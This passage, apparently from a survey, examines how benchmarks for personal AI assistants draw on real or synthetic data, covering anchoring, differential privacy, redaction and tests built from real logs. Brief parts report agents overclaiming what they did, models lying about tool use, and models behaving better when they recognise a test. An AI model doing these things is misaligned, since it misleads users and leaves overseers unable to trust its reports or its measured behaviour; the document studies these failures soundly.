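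A check on wording can miss a synthetic note that repeats a real client's story in different words. Lin and colleagues therefore tested whether the real notes used as examples were closer to the synthetic notes than other real notes were. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, the result was 0.48 for the facts and 0.53 for the prose. They also read all 146 examples by hand and found no remaining identifiers. This is more checking than most builders do, but the test is simple, and a more sophisticated attack might succeed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these checks are not a formal guarantee.

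### LUNAR: real records as scaffolding

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *LUNAR*, used the heaviest anchor of the four projects. LUNAR tests whether a model can personalise its answers from twelve weeks of someone's app activity, such as meals, shopping, hotel bookings and train rides. It has 150 users with 143,008 records, or about 11 a day each. The anchors are anonymised logs from a large commercial service platform, and they enter at every stage:

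1. The pipeline starts from a real user's demographic record. A model expands it into a profile by choosing among 13 categories of interest and filling them in, for example with "Cantonese cuisine" under dining.
2. The model plans the twelve weeks from the top down. Each week gets a theme, such as a business trip, then each day gets a plan, and each part of a day gets a scene. The real user's totals, spending and times of day guide the weekly theme, and the user's actual events guide the days. A metro ride in the morning leads to a commute in the plan.
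3. A check runs in both directions. It asks whether the days fit the week's theme, then reconstructs the theme from the smallest pieces and compares it with the original. The pipeline regenerates weeks that score badly.
4. For each part of a day, the model sees the real records from that time, word for word, and writes new ones with matching times, categories and places.
5. The pipeline deletes the real records and replaces names, phone numbers and similar details in the profile with anonymous tokens.

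Suppose Gwen's log showed a bus fare at 8:05 and a £3.20 coffee at 8:30 on most weekdays. With both records as input, the model might write a morning for her invented double with a fare at 8:10 and a coffee for £3.40. The double would keep Gwen's habit, so LUNAR can preserve something about an individual that a census table can't. But the original records would still influence the output after they were deleted. If Gwen were the only customer who bought a pastry on the same ferry every Thursday, her double might do so too. Zhang and colleagues don't report any checks for copying like those of Lin and colleagues.

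The connection to real data may also be weakest in the records that matter most, those needed to answer the test questions. Zhang and colleagues work out which records would help to answer each question, then "retrieve or synthesize" them. When the log contains nothing suitable, the model writes evidence to fit the question, as in PersonaBench.

### How much the anchors helped

To measure the effect of the anchors, Zhang and colleagues generated a second version without them and compared both versions with real users whose data they had held back. They also compared groups of real users with each other, a baseline that most such studies lack. The table shows Jensen-Shannon divergences, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

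| | Real and real | With anchors | Without anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts spent | 0.037 (0.012–0.102) | 0.105 (0.047–0.196) | 0.330 (0.234–0.447) |
| Time of each kind of activity | 0.060 (0.030–0.103) | 0.060 (0.033–0.098) | 0.078 (0.045–0.129) |

For spending, Zhang and colleagues report a 68% reduction, which takes zero as the target. Relative to the real baseline of 0.037, the anchors closed (0.330 − 0.105) / (0.330 − 0.037) of the gap, or about 77%. The effect is large, and the intervals with and without anchors don't overlap. It also makes sense, because a model can infer that someone likes good restaurants but has little basis for estimating how many of her payments are for £4 and how many for £40.

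The result for timing is much weaker. The anchored version matches the real baseline exactly, but the version without anchors is only 0.018 away, and all three intervals overlap so heavily that chance could explain the whole difference.

The measure of timing is also coarse, because it sorts events into only 12 bins, six four-hour periods for weekdays and six for weekends. The 31 messages that Gwen sends in 80 minutes on Wednesday night would count the same if she had spaced them evenly over an evening, or over twelve weeks of evenings. A corpus with no bursts could therefore still get a perfect timing score. These pooled figures also don't show whether individuals differ from one another as much as they should.

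### The comparison with other synthetic logs

Zhang and colleagues next compared LUNAR with two corpora that models wrote without real logs. *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains fifteen months of activity in 16 apps for each of ten personas, whose jobs and habits change with the seasons and with life events. *Mem-PAL* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) contains about nine months of Chinese-language phone logs and conversations for each of 100 invented users. The comparison covers only payments and travel, which appear in all three corpora, and uses the same 12 time bins.

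| Corpus | Divergence from real users | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mem-PAL | 0.085 | 0.077–0.096 |
| DynamicMem | 0.045 | 0.043–0.135 |
| LUNAR | 0.028 | 0.024–0.036 |

LUNAR comes out ahead, but the comparison probably favored it. Zhang and colleagues describe the reference group as held-out real users, which suggests that they used the same platform as the people behind the anchors, although the description doesn't confirm it. If so, LUNAR was imitating the same population it was measured against. One of DynamicMem's personas is a coatings consultant in Pittsburgh, whose daily routine shouldn't match that of a Chinese service's customers. (Several of LUNAR's makers worked at Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay.) Nationality can't fully explain the results, because Mem-PAL is also Chinese and did worst. But platforms also differ in what they log as a payment and when.

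DynamicMem's result also comes from only ten people, which is reflected in its wide interval, and small samples tend to inflate this kind of divergence. The comparison doesn't include the divergence between two groups of real users, so it isn't clear how much of even LUNAR's 0.028 comes from a difference between synthetic and real data.

A fairer comparison would use real users of a different platform, preferably in another country. LUNAR might still do better, since people everywhere eat lunch around midday and a model without anchors may get even that slightly wrong. If a builder only wants to test an assistant for the platform that supplied the anchors, comparing against that platform's users is fine. Either way, it remains unclear whether the anchors change an assistant's score, because Zhang and colleagues tested 19 models on LUNAR but report no scores on the version without anchors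 or on real logs.

### A guarantee against leaks

Tests for copying can only catch the leaks that someone thought to look for. Differential privacy offers a guarantee that holds whatever an attacker tries. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and *Formally Private Definitions, Fundamental Mechanisms, and Algorithms* gives the definition in an equivalent form. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs and every two datasets X and X′ that differ by one record,

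Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S]

Here ε is a positive number that limits the loss of privacy, and smaller values protect more. Let X be the data with Gwen's record and X′ the data without it. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so a result that had a 10% chance without her record has at most a 27% chance with it. The rule also applies with X and X′ exchanged, so the chance with her record is at least 3.7%. Anyone who sees the result can learn little about whether her record was there.

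A builder can achieve this for counts by adding Laplace noise, a random number that is usually near zero. At scale 1, the chance that the noise exceeds a positive number t is ½e^(−t). When one person can change a count by at most 1, noise of scale 1 gives an ε of 1.

Suppose 10,000 volunteers let a program look for private nicknames, and each contributes one phrase to a tally of a million possible phrases. The program adds noise of scale 1 to every count, including the zeros, and publishes the phrases whose noisy count is above 20. The chance that even one unused phrase is published is about one in a thousand. A phrase that a hundred people share will be published virtually every time. Gwen's "the Undertaker", with a count of 1, would need noise above 19 to be published, which has a chance of about three in a billion.

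Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would let her nickname through 70% of the time, but it would also let through 30% of the phrases that nobody uses. The list would then contain some 300,000 false entries, and nobody could tell that the nickname was real. The privacy guarantee is designed to have this effect, but it conflicts with what a realistic test needs, because a habit is idiosyncratic only when few others share it. A University of Washington lecture, *Lecture 26 differential privacy*, lists the same property as a fairness problem: the method "hides contribution of small groups, by design".

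The outcome depends on what counts as one record, which NIST, the American standards agency, calls the unit of privacy. If the unit is a single message and Gwen has written "the Undertaker" in 300 messages, the count is 300 and the nickname gets published, which reveals her habit even though the guarantee protects each message. For personal archives the unit has to be the person, and even that is not quite enough here, because Isobel's phone contains the nickname too. When two people's data reveal the same thing, the limit for the pair is e^(2ε), or about 7.4 instead of 2.7 when ε is 1.

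### Apple's votes from the phone

Apple described a working system of this kind in April 2025, in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. The company wanted to improve features such as summaries using synthetic emails that resembled its users' emails, without collecting any real ones.

A language model first writes a large set of messages on many topics, without any information about what users write. Apple's example is an invitation to play tennis the next day. The company converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few of the owner's recent emails and picks the closest. It adds noise when it reports its choice, so Apple learns which synthetic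 messages are picked most often but not which one any single device picked. Apple can then write variations on the most frequently picked messages, for instance replacing tennis with football, and repeat the process.

Adding the noise on the device means that Apple never holds the true answers, but more people have to share a trait before Apple can detect it. In an invented example, 100,000 phones each answer yes or no, truthfully three quarters of the time, which gives an ε of about 1.1. The estimated number of true yeses then has a standard error of about 270, so the noise also hides a habit shared by a hundred people. This fits Apple's description of its custom emoji system, in which hundreds of people must use a term before the company can discover it. The email system sets its noise in the same way.

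The votes do much the same job as reweighting a test and have the same weakness. They can show that the model wrote too many invitations and too few delivery notices, but can't add a kind of message the model never wrote. If Gwen's phone sampled an email saying "undertaker moved AGAIN. fri now", it would vote for whichever invented message was nearest, perhaps one about a funeral. Each vote also concerns a single email, so the method could improve the mix of emails in a synthetic inbox without making them seem to belong to one person. Apple says the results can be used for testing as well as training, but gives no figures on how much closer they are to real email.

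Newer methods produce better text with a similar trade-off. *DP-RFT* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write samples, with rewards computed from a private corpus that the model never reads. It was tested on news articles, meeting transcripts, chatbot conversations and medical abstracts. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) instead groups the embeddings of private texts into clusters under differential privacy, then uses the clusters to guide a model that writes new text. The limit in the nickname example applies to both methods, since a reward or a cluster that noticeably reflected one person's habit would break the privacy guarantee. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which differentially private text served important subgroups poorly.

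### Statistics about peculiarity

A test builder, however, only needs to know how many people have a private name for a professional they deal with, not Gwen's own nickname. That count might be in the hundreds. Other useful figures would be the share of people who use unread messages as a to-do list and how widely typical message length varies between people. A builder could publish such figures under differential privacy with little loss of accuracy, then have a program give each invented person habits at realistic rates. This would partly resolve the conflict, although somebody still has to think of the habits to ask about.

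Combinations of habits are harder to preserve. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 volunteers have such a nickname, 300 use unread messages as reminders, and 300 make a new contact whenever someone changes jobs. Noise of scale 1 barely changes these counts. But if the habits are unrelated, about nine people will have any given two of them, which is below the threshold of 20, and probably nobody will have all three, as Gwen does. A generator using the published figures could give each habit to the right number of people, but it would have no evidence of how often two habits occur in the same person unless they were closely related.

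## Turning real logs into tests

A log of what Gwen Tabor asked an assistant to do would show which of her habits go together, which is hard to learn from published statistics. Several groups have therefore taken logs of real sessions between people and agents, removed what they couldn't release, and turned the rest into tasks for other agents.

Suppose Gwen types "send paul numbers the p/roll thing, right one this time". To turn this message into a test, researchers need to get permission to use it, remove the identifying details, recreate a folder with both last year's spreadsheet and this year's, and write a check that the right file went to the right person. If any step fails, they can't use the session, and even the steps that succeed tend to change it.

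### RealClawBench, step by step

In *RealClawBench*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) made 281 tasks from sessions with OpenClaw, the assistant for personal computers. All the sessions came from the ordinary work of employees at the organisation that ran this copy of OpenClaw. The organisation authorised the research in advance under its own rules on employee data and excluded customers and members of the public. Such approval is much easier to get than permission from everyone who ever wrote to Gwen, but it limits the test to one workplace.

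The logs held 450,766 calls to language models, which the researchers grouped into sessions and then filtered:

| Stage | Number left | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 110,170 | |
| Sessions in which the agent had tools | 76,155 | Sessions with no tools available |
| Requests from people | 40,713 | Scheduled jobs, system templates and other automatic messages |
| Clear and safe requests | 6,995 | Requests with unclear intent or unsuitable length, secrets, duplicates, continuations of earlier work |
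| Checkable requests | 5,260 | Failed or unclear sessions with no verifiable end state |
| Drafted tasks | 414 | Sessions that the researchers didn't build into a task |
| Released tasks | 281 | Ambiguous, unstable or irreproducible tasks |

About one in 271 tool-using sessions became a task. The largest proportional drop, from 5,260 to 414, probably reflects both a decision about how many tasks to build and failed attempts to build them. Gwen's message might not have made it past the fourth row, because "right one this time" continues an earlier exchange.

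Lv and colleagues used evidence from each selected session to rebuild the files, software and settings that the agent had at the start. If a task depended on a private service, they replaced the service with a stand-in that behaves the same way, or rejected the task. They also rewrote the request to stand alone by spelling out references and removing private details. Gwen's message might become "Email payroll_march.xlsx to the accountant, Paul Deane". The agent would no longer have to work out who Paul Numbers is or which spreadsheet she means.

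A program decides whether the agent succeeded by inspecting the files and output the agent leaves behind. In one task, the agent has to repair code that could expose a user's access token in an error message. The program checks that the leak is gone, that the error still occurs when it should, that the surrounding functions remain, and that the agent printed a required confirmation. Some models repaired the code but failed because they didn't print the confirmation. This kind of check gives the same verdict every time, but it sometimes gives no credit for useful work. It also can't assess tasks that depend on taste, so the researchers removed them.

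Before release, they ran agents on the drafts to find bugs, such as missing context or instructions that gave away the solution. They then audited all 281 packages, including the files, checks and metadata, and found no remaining identifiers or credentials.

Fourteen models attempted each task three times, with a limit of ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average success rate, at 65.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 65.0%. GPT-OSS 120B came last with 42.7%. The top two models each solved 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, so some of their failures were on tasks they could solve. Stronger models have come out since then.

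Lv and colleagues repeated the procedure on later logs without changing the rules. They got 34 more tasks from 11,638 tool-using sessions, a slightly lower yield than before. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks by 71.6% to 61.8%, but that gap is only about three tasks. The procedure's ability to supply new tasks as old ones enter training data is a more useful result than this comparison.

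### How much of the original mix survived

A filter that keeps one session in 271 could easily change the kind of work in the test, so Lv and colleagues compared the final tasks with the 76,155 tool-using sessions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two was 0.029 for task type, 0.023 for number of user turns, 0.045 for number of available tools and 0.023 for number of tool calls. They conclude that the filtering preserved the observable patterns of real use.

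That is roughly right, but noticeable shifts are possible even with numbers this small. A divergence of 0.045 is compatible with a total variation distance of up to 0.25. With five task types and 281 cases, chance alone would produce a divergence of only about 0.003, so the mix of types did change. Some of the change was deliberate, because the researchers reserved a minimum number of places for rare kinds of task.

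A second comparison in the same paper, using different categories, gives a divergence of 0.146 and a total variation distance of 0.27, which means about a quarter of the tasks would have to change category to match the sessions. RealClawBench is still closer to real OpenClaw use than any other test in the comparison. The next closest, WildClawBench, has a divergence of 0.283, and SWE-bench, a test of software repair, has 0.615. RealClawBench was also the closest when Lv and colleagues compared the tests with the later logs, which supplied none of its 281 tasks.

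None of this measures how people phrase their requests. For that, Lv and colleagues scored the instructions in several tests on eight signals, such as whether an instruction names a file or sets a constraint. RealClawBench averaged 6.37 out of 8, compared with 4.73 for the next-highest test, and they treat this as a sign that it is close to real demand. However, they scored the rewritten instructions rather than the employees' original messages, and making a request stand alone adds exactly these details. The originals were probably vaguer, since the paper gives implicit and underspecified intent as one reason real requests are hard to use.

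The filters may also have changed the difficulty of the tests, since some of the sessions they removed may have failed because the request was hard. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that requests involving private services, credentials, unreleasable files or graphical interfaces were more likely to drop out or become simpler. Much of a programmer's work is in files that researchers can rebuild. Gwen's requests mostly involve an inbox, a calendar and other people, so this procedure would probably lose more of them.

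RealClawBench also defines a score that weights each type of task by its share of the original sessions, but weighting can't correct for kinds of request that no task represents.

### K-Bench: keep the request, give up the answer key

For *K-Bench*, by contrast, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt nothing and wrote no reference answers. They drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 on K-Dense Web, an agent service for scientists, and used each session's first message verbatim, with its attached files. Their only later filter was to drop sessions that any of the nine models failed to complete, which left 178. They needed this filter because some models refuse certain requests on safety grounds, and a fair comparison needs the same tasks for every model.

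K-Bench lost 11% of its sample, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether anyone could write a check for the request. The requests kept their natural spread, with a median length of 96 bytes (about 15 words) in the shortest quarter and 6,217 bytes in the longest. Seventy percent come with at least one file. But a sample of 178 is too small to cover rare requests. A kind of request that makes up one session in 500 has about a 70% chance of being absent.

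Three language models scored eight aspects of every run, such as scientific accuracy and communication, without being told which model had produced it. They could open the files that each agent left behind. A score of 8 out of 10 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, but the 95% interval ran from 7.80 to 8.23, and two of the three judges ranked Claude Opus 5 higher. Depending on the judge, zero, one or two models reached 8. Brueckner and colleagues conclude that the judges largely agree on the order of the models, except at the top, where the order is unresolved, but that the level of the scores depends on the judge.

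RealClawBench offers some evidence on how far to trust such judges. Lv and colleagues compared a language model's verdicts on the 281 tasks with people's. The model agreed with people in 31.7% of cases when it saw only the agent's final output, and in 81.5% when it could also see the results of the checks, a summary of the agent's actions and other evidence from the run. The K-Bench judges had transcripts and files, which should help, but no checks written for each task. Even when the three judges agree, they may share a mistake, and K-Bench has no scores from human experts to compare with theirs.

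A RealClawBench score is a success rate that another laboratory can reproduce, but it applies only to requests for which somebody could rebuild the files and write a check. K-Bench shows how models compare on nearly everything its users sent, and where they fall short. For example, 47.9% of runs ended without any file, and judges found that agents had claimed too much in 31.4% of assessments. A program that checks only the end state would miss such a claim if the files were correct. But K-Bench can't establish what share of requests a model handles correctly, and outsiders can't repeat it because its tasks are private.

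Using only the first message also means that nobody answers the agent's questions, whereas a scientist who sent a vague request normally would. An agent that sensibly asks for clarification and stops may therefore score worse than one that guesses. RealClawBench mostly avoids this problem by making the requests clearer, while K-Bench leaves them vague and provides no one to clarify them.

### Keeping the mess in the folder

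For *DuMateBench*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned anonymised sessions from the agent platform DuMate into 200 tasks, such as writing reports and editing spreadsheets. They chose one request from each session and froze the state just before it, including the earlier conversation and the files. If the user or agent had later overwritten an essential file, they restored the earlier version or dropped the task. This stops the agent under test from finding the original agent's solution in the folder.

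The folders keep their clutter, which includes old drafts, irrelevant documents and files with similar names but different contents. This is rare and valuable, because the clutter comes from people's own work and nobody had to estimate how much to add. In a separate experiment, Niu and colleagues added backups, duplicates, conflicting values and corrupted text. At the highest level, this noise affected every file in a folder, up to a limit of ten. They ran five agent programs with Claude Opus 4.8 as the underlying model:

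| Agent program | Points lost with the most added noise |
|---|---|
| Hermes | 20.1 |
| Claude Code | 18.5 |
| OpenCode | 10.5 |
| OpenClaw | 9.5 |
| DuMate | 1.7 |

The same language model performed very differently depending on the program around it, so a test on noisy data measures the whole assistant. DuMate's advantage calls for some caution, because the tasks come from DuMate's own sessions and some of the researchers work at Baidu, which developed it. The test with added noise also reveals little about how natural clutter affects scores, because the baseline already contains that clutter. A version of the same folders without it would have provided one of the few direct measurements of this effect.

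Niu and colleagues removed some kinds of mess when they turned real sessions into tests. They merged all the messages that made up a request into a single instruction, and their reviewers kept a task only if the folder contained enough information to complete it and no contradictions. Gwen's three calendar entries for one meeting would have been a reason to repair or reject the task, as they would be in most synthetic corpora. Tests built from real sessions still lose this kind of mess if the answer key requires every question to have a clear answer.

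DuMateBench bases 30% of its score on 1,257 fixed checks and 70% on a language model's rating of the finished work. The rating lets the benchmark include reports and presentations that a program can't fully assess, but it also makes most of the score depend on the model's judgment.

### Letting people's own actions supply the answer

Shopping records can also supply the answers for a test. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can predict what someone will buy, given a vague search such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day) and up to 60 days of their earlier activity on a video and shopping platform. The correct answer is the product the person bought, so nobody has to interview the shopper or write a rubric.

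Yang and colleagues filtered the records down to 5,648 clean cases. They started with people who had interacted with products, videos or livestreams at least five times on each of the preceding 30 days. They kept sessions in which a person searched at least twice, viewed at least ten products or videos, and bought something within half an hour. At least nine of the rejected products had to be in the same category as the purchase. They also discarded views shorter than ten seconds. The resulting cases cover determined shoppers and leave out much of the idle scrolling in a real history.

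The planned release changes the records further. It replaces brand and product names with similar ones, consistently within each case so that searches, histories and products still match. It also makes times and prices less precise and omits the raw logs. The records still show what the task needs, such as a preference for cotton or a certain size. But the changes make the data unsuitable for other purposes, like studying bursts of activity, which requires more precise times.

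One experiment makes a clear case for using real records. GPT-5.2 had to pick out the product a shopper had bought, based on the vague search. It succeeded 95.9% of the time when the alternatives were drawn at random from the whole dataset, but only 25.6% of the time when they were products the shopper had looked at. Guessing would succeed about 7% of the time, since there are 14 products on average. Random alternatives are easy to reject because they don't fit the search, while choosing among products that somebody seriously considered requires knowing something about that person.

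Both versions use the same histories and purchases, so the comparison isn't between real and synthetic shoppers. But it shows how much a score can depend on whether the wrong answers resemble the right one, as other people's plans did in ProEvent. A builder who invents one accountant and fills the rest of Gwen's inbox with newsletters may be making the same mistake as someone who uses random products as the wrong answers.

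GPT-5.2 also gained little from the histories. Its success rate was 23.8% without history and 25.6% with 60 earlier records. A conventional recommendation model trained on such data rose from 14.1% to 25.9%. The histories therefore contain useful information that the language model mostly failed to use. Purchases are an imperfect answer key, though, because what people buy also depends on what the platform shows them and what is in stock.

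### From conversation to persona

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), which tests chatbots that offer emotional support, keeps even less of the original text. It uses 500 invented people, each with a Chinese and an English version. Of these, 417 each correspond to a different real conversation, and the other 83 fill gaps in coverage.

For each real conversation, the researchers extracted a description of the person, what had happened, what the person wanted, and what they would reveal only to someone they trusted. A language model rewrote the result and people reviewed it. Names became roles, such as "the user's mother", towns became other towns of similar size, and dates became intervals, such as "three days ago". The English versions also replace institutions and customs with Western ones. During the test, a model trained partly on real users' messages plays the person.

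This preserves combinations that a census can't supply, such as one person's fear about an upcoming marriage. It also keeps notes on how the person speaks. But a simulator generates the words, and it may not reproduce the private vocabulary of the individual behind the persona.

Liu and colleagues also changed the mix on purpose. They wanted to cover ten abilities they had derived from psychological theory, and the natural distribution would have contained too few cases of some kinds. Conversations about partners fell from 47.7% of the labelled source material to 10.8% of the release, and the share of women fell from 93% to 66.8%. Acute crises were excluded for ethical reasons. The test can compare chatbots on the ten abilities, but its average score isn't an estimate of how well they would do with the original users.

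*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a Mac with 676 tasks, such as adding a reminder or finding a code in an email. Team members wrote or adapted 169 basic tasks and made four versions of each. Almost all of the content is synthetic, invented by the team or generated by a language model, but they adapted some emails, notes and documents from their own computers.

The team members consented to this use of their data. For other people mentioned in it, they relied on replacing names, addresses, phone numbers and file names, and on rewriting any text that might identify someone. Some of the records have real origins but the team designed the requests, whereas MyPCBench put realistic requests to an invented inbox. Since the owners are computer science students and each item was rewritten by hand, little of what makes their computers peculiar probably remains.

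The six projects can be placed roughly in order, from nearly raw to nearly synthetic:

| Test | What remains from real people | What the makers changed |
|---|---|---|
| K-Bench | First message and attached files, word for word | Dropped later messages; keep the tasks private |
| DuMateBench | Earlier conversation, files and clutter | Merged the request into one instruction; added faults |
| APeB | Searches, views and purchases | Replaced names; blurred times and prices; removed short views |
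| RealClawBench | The job to be done and evidence of the workspace | Rewrote the request; rebuilt or replaced files and services |
| CompanionBench | One person's situation and history, in outline | Turned most conversations into personas; invented the rest |
| MacAgentBench | Some emails, notes and documents | Invented the tasks and most of the content |

The middle of the order is debatable, because a project can keep the behaviour and change the words, or keep the words and change the behaviour. ProAgentBench, whose volunteers reviewed their own screenshots, would be near the top. A test of Gwen's assistant would need one person's email, calendar, messages and contacts over several months, with the connections between them intact, and none of the six provides this.

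### The Enron emails and other public collections

Some real records are already public. The best known are the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published them in 2003 while investigating the company. The version most researchers use contains about half a million messages from around 150 people, many of them senior managers. It has no attachments, and its curators removed some messages at the request of former employees.

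The collection has much of what synthetic email lacks, including typing errors, private jokes, unexplained abbreviations and colleagues who are annoyed with each other. Messages also refer to earlier messages and to phone calls that left no record. The collection is therefore useful for studying how people write to one another at work, and several builders have compared their synthetic emails with it.

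The Enron email is a poor stand-in for a modern inbox, however. The messages are about 25 years old, from before smartphones and before most receipts and delivery notices arrived by email. They also lack the links that fill recent private email, as the comparison in PersonaTrace showed. The people all worked for one energy company, many of them during a crisis. A manager there had assistants and lawyers, and probably didn't use her work account to arrange a lift for her son. An assistant's score on Enron email may therefore be a weak guide to how well it would serve a practice manager in Leeds.

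Language models have also very likely been trained on these emails. The Pile, a large public collection of training text from 2020, includes them, and many websites and papers quote them. A model may therefore be able to answer questions about who the executives were and what happened to the company without searching the emails. Researchers can partly check for this by asking the test questions without giving the model the emails. If it still answers a question correctly, that question doesn't test its ability to search. Changing the names only partly helps, because the events may still be recognisable.

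Access restrictions reduce this problem. The Avocado collection, for example, contains emails and attachments from 279 accounts at a defunct technology company, and researchers have to sign an agreement before they can use it. But it too covers only one company's work email. Public collections of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat, are larger and more recent. They show what people ask, but they don't include the inbox or files an agent would need to carry out a personal request.

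### Running the test where the logs are

A company can test a new model on real records without releasing them. OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT conversations, using a method it calls Deployment Simulation, which *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes. The researchers take a de-identified conversation with a recent model, keep the opening unchanged, including up to several turns by the user and the earlier model, and have the new model write the next reply. They repeat this over a representative sample to estimate how often the new model would misbehave in ordinary use.

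OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, covering models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4. It used only conversations from people who let their data be used to improve models, and software first removed account details and other identifying information. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as lying about tool use, and published only aggregate results.

In the study of GPT-5.4, when a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A set of deliberately challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, close to chance. This is good evidence that the mix of conversations matters. But the challenging prompts weren't meant to resemble ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well a careful synthetic imitation of everyday conversations would have done.

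The study also looked at whether models can tell that they are being tested. Traditional tests often had features that gave them away, while openings from real conversations mostly didn't, and on these measures the simulated conversations were much closer to real use. OpenAI notes elsewhere that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user, which would make the measured rate of misbehaviour too low.

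Invented inboxes could have the same weakness. An agent has some reason to suspect a test if its user is Michael Scott, a character from *The Office*, or if a month of email contains no newsletters. This may not matter much when the task is to find an appointment, since the agent would presumably try either way, but it matters more when the test is whether the agent will forward a confidential message or admit that it sent the wrong file. However, OpenAI's results concern chat conversations, and inboxes may contain different clues.

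Deployment Simulation works without an answer key because it looks for behaviour that would be wrong whatever the facts were. To test whether an assistant found the right time for Gwen's meeting, the company would still need to know the time. The user's reaction can sometimes reveal a mistake. In another project, OpenAI had language models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. Similarly, if Gwen replied "no, he moved it to friday", that would show that the assistant had given her the wrong day. The method would miss errors that she never noticed, or noticed only after the conversation ended.

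Agents are also harder to replay than conversations. The new model might open a different email or run a different search, so the company needs a copy of the inbox as it was at that moment and a safe place for any messages the agent sends. DuMateBench solves part of this by saving the files as they were before each request. Even a test of a single reply begins with a conversation that contains the earlier model's answers, and the new model might have led that conversation elsewhere.

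Outsiders can't check the results if the logs stay inside the company. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examine whether other groups can apply the same method to public WildChat conversations instead of private ones. No comparable public data exists for personal assistants. An outside group could still send its test to the company, or to volunteers' own devices, and receive only the scores. But it would have to trust that the records were representative and that whoever ran the test had followed the instructions.

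## What redaction removes and what it leaves exposed

Companies usually redact their logs before sharing copies with outside researchers. Redaction can remove clues that an agent needs, or leave clues that let a stranger work out whose records they are.

### One message, redacted four ways

Suppose Gwen Tabor sends her sister this message: "undertaker moved AGAIN, fri 6 march now. can you get Rory? pual wants the p/roll". An assistant with access to Gwen's records could work out that her accountant, Paul Deane, has moved their meeting and wants the payroll figures.

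| Method | Result | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "undertaker moved AGAIN, now. can you get? wants the p/roll" | The day, and how many people the message mentions |
| Masking with a label | "undertaker moved AGAIN, (DATE) now. can you get (NAME)? (NAME) wants the p/roll" | The day, and whether either person appears elsewhere in her records |
| Surrogates | "undertaker moved AGAIN, fri 17 april now. can you get Callum? Martin wants the p/roll" | The misspelling, and the link to any record where Deane has a different false name |
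| Rewriting | "The accountant has postponed our meeting until later this week. Could you collect my son? The accountant needs the payroll figures." | The exact day, the nickname and Gwen's way of writing |

Rewriting also states that the Undertaker is the accountant and that Rory is her son, which the agent would otherwise have to work out. The other methods leave "undertaker" in place, because a program that looks for names would treat it as an ordinary word. The same program might also miss the misspelling "pual", which would leave a clue to Deane's real name.

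For surrogates to work across a whole phone, every app has to use the same replacements. If Paul Deane becomes Martin Hale, "Paul Numbers" has to become "Martin Numbers" and "PD / practice accounts" has to become "MH / practice accounts". If the program overlooks the calendar entry, the agent will have to resolve a mismatch that wasn't on Gwen's phone. Keeping the misspelling would mean turning "pual" into something like "matrin".

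Dates raise a similar problem. Moving every date forward six weeks preserves their order, the gaps between them and the days of the week. But 6 March becomes 17 April, which is after the British tax year ends on 5 April, so a message about finishing something before the tax year ends would no longer make sense.

### Surrogates in hospital notes

Boag, Naumann and Szolovits (2018), in *Towards the Creation of a Large Corpus of Synthetically-Identified Clinical Notes*, worked with MIMIC-III, a public collection of about 2.1 million notes on intensive-care patients in which labels had already replaced some 12.6 million identifying details. They replaced the labels for patients and hospitals with surrogate names so that other researchers could develop programs for finding identifying details without seeing real ones. They drew people's names according to their frequency in the American population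 and hospital names at random from a list.

After training on 1,000 files, a simple program found 96% of the words in patients' names and 89% of those in hospitals' names. Boag and colleagues warn that surrogate names may lack the natural variety of real ones, including misspellings, which makes the task slightly easier, but they didn't measure by how much. The program could also check words against lists of common names and hospitals, which probably helped more with surrogates drawn from lists than it would with mistyped real names.

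They also say they didn't track which labels referred to the same patient, so one person could have several names. They add that up to 15% of the details the original redaction program had removed weren't identifying, so some surrogates replaced ordinary words. In Gwen's records, a similar mistake could turn "I've paid the bill" into "I've paid the Martin". An agent might then search her contacts for someone who doesn't exist.

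Surrogates have an advantage over labels when the redaction program misses a real name. The missed name stands out in a text full of labels, but a reader can't easily tell it from the false names in a text that uses surrogates.

### Dropping the text, or the whole record

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests methods for catching failures by AI agents, is close to the extreme case of redaction. Its data include 1,187 agent configurations, each of which lists the agent's tools and originally described its task or role. Some descriptions contained their writers' contact details, so the researchers removed all the descriptions and published sorted keywords instead, limited mostly to terms that their own scanning program needs or that relate to the agent's tools.

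The keywords are enough to rerun that scanner, but a new method that needs full sentences can't use them. The same treatment would make Gwen's message useless for testing an assistant, because it might leave only "march", "moved" and "p/roll", with no indication of who moved what.

Even this redaction didn't fully solve the privacy problem. Zhao and colleagues searched the released records for seven patterns, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and found none, but they note that indirect identifiers may remain. The records still include each configuration's public source, because otherwise nobody could check the data. Earlier public versions, which contain the full descriptions, also remain accessible in the project's history.

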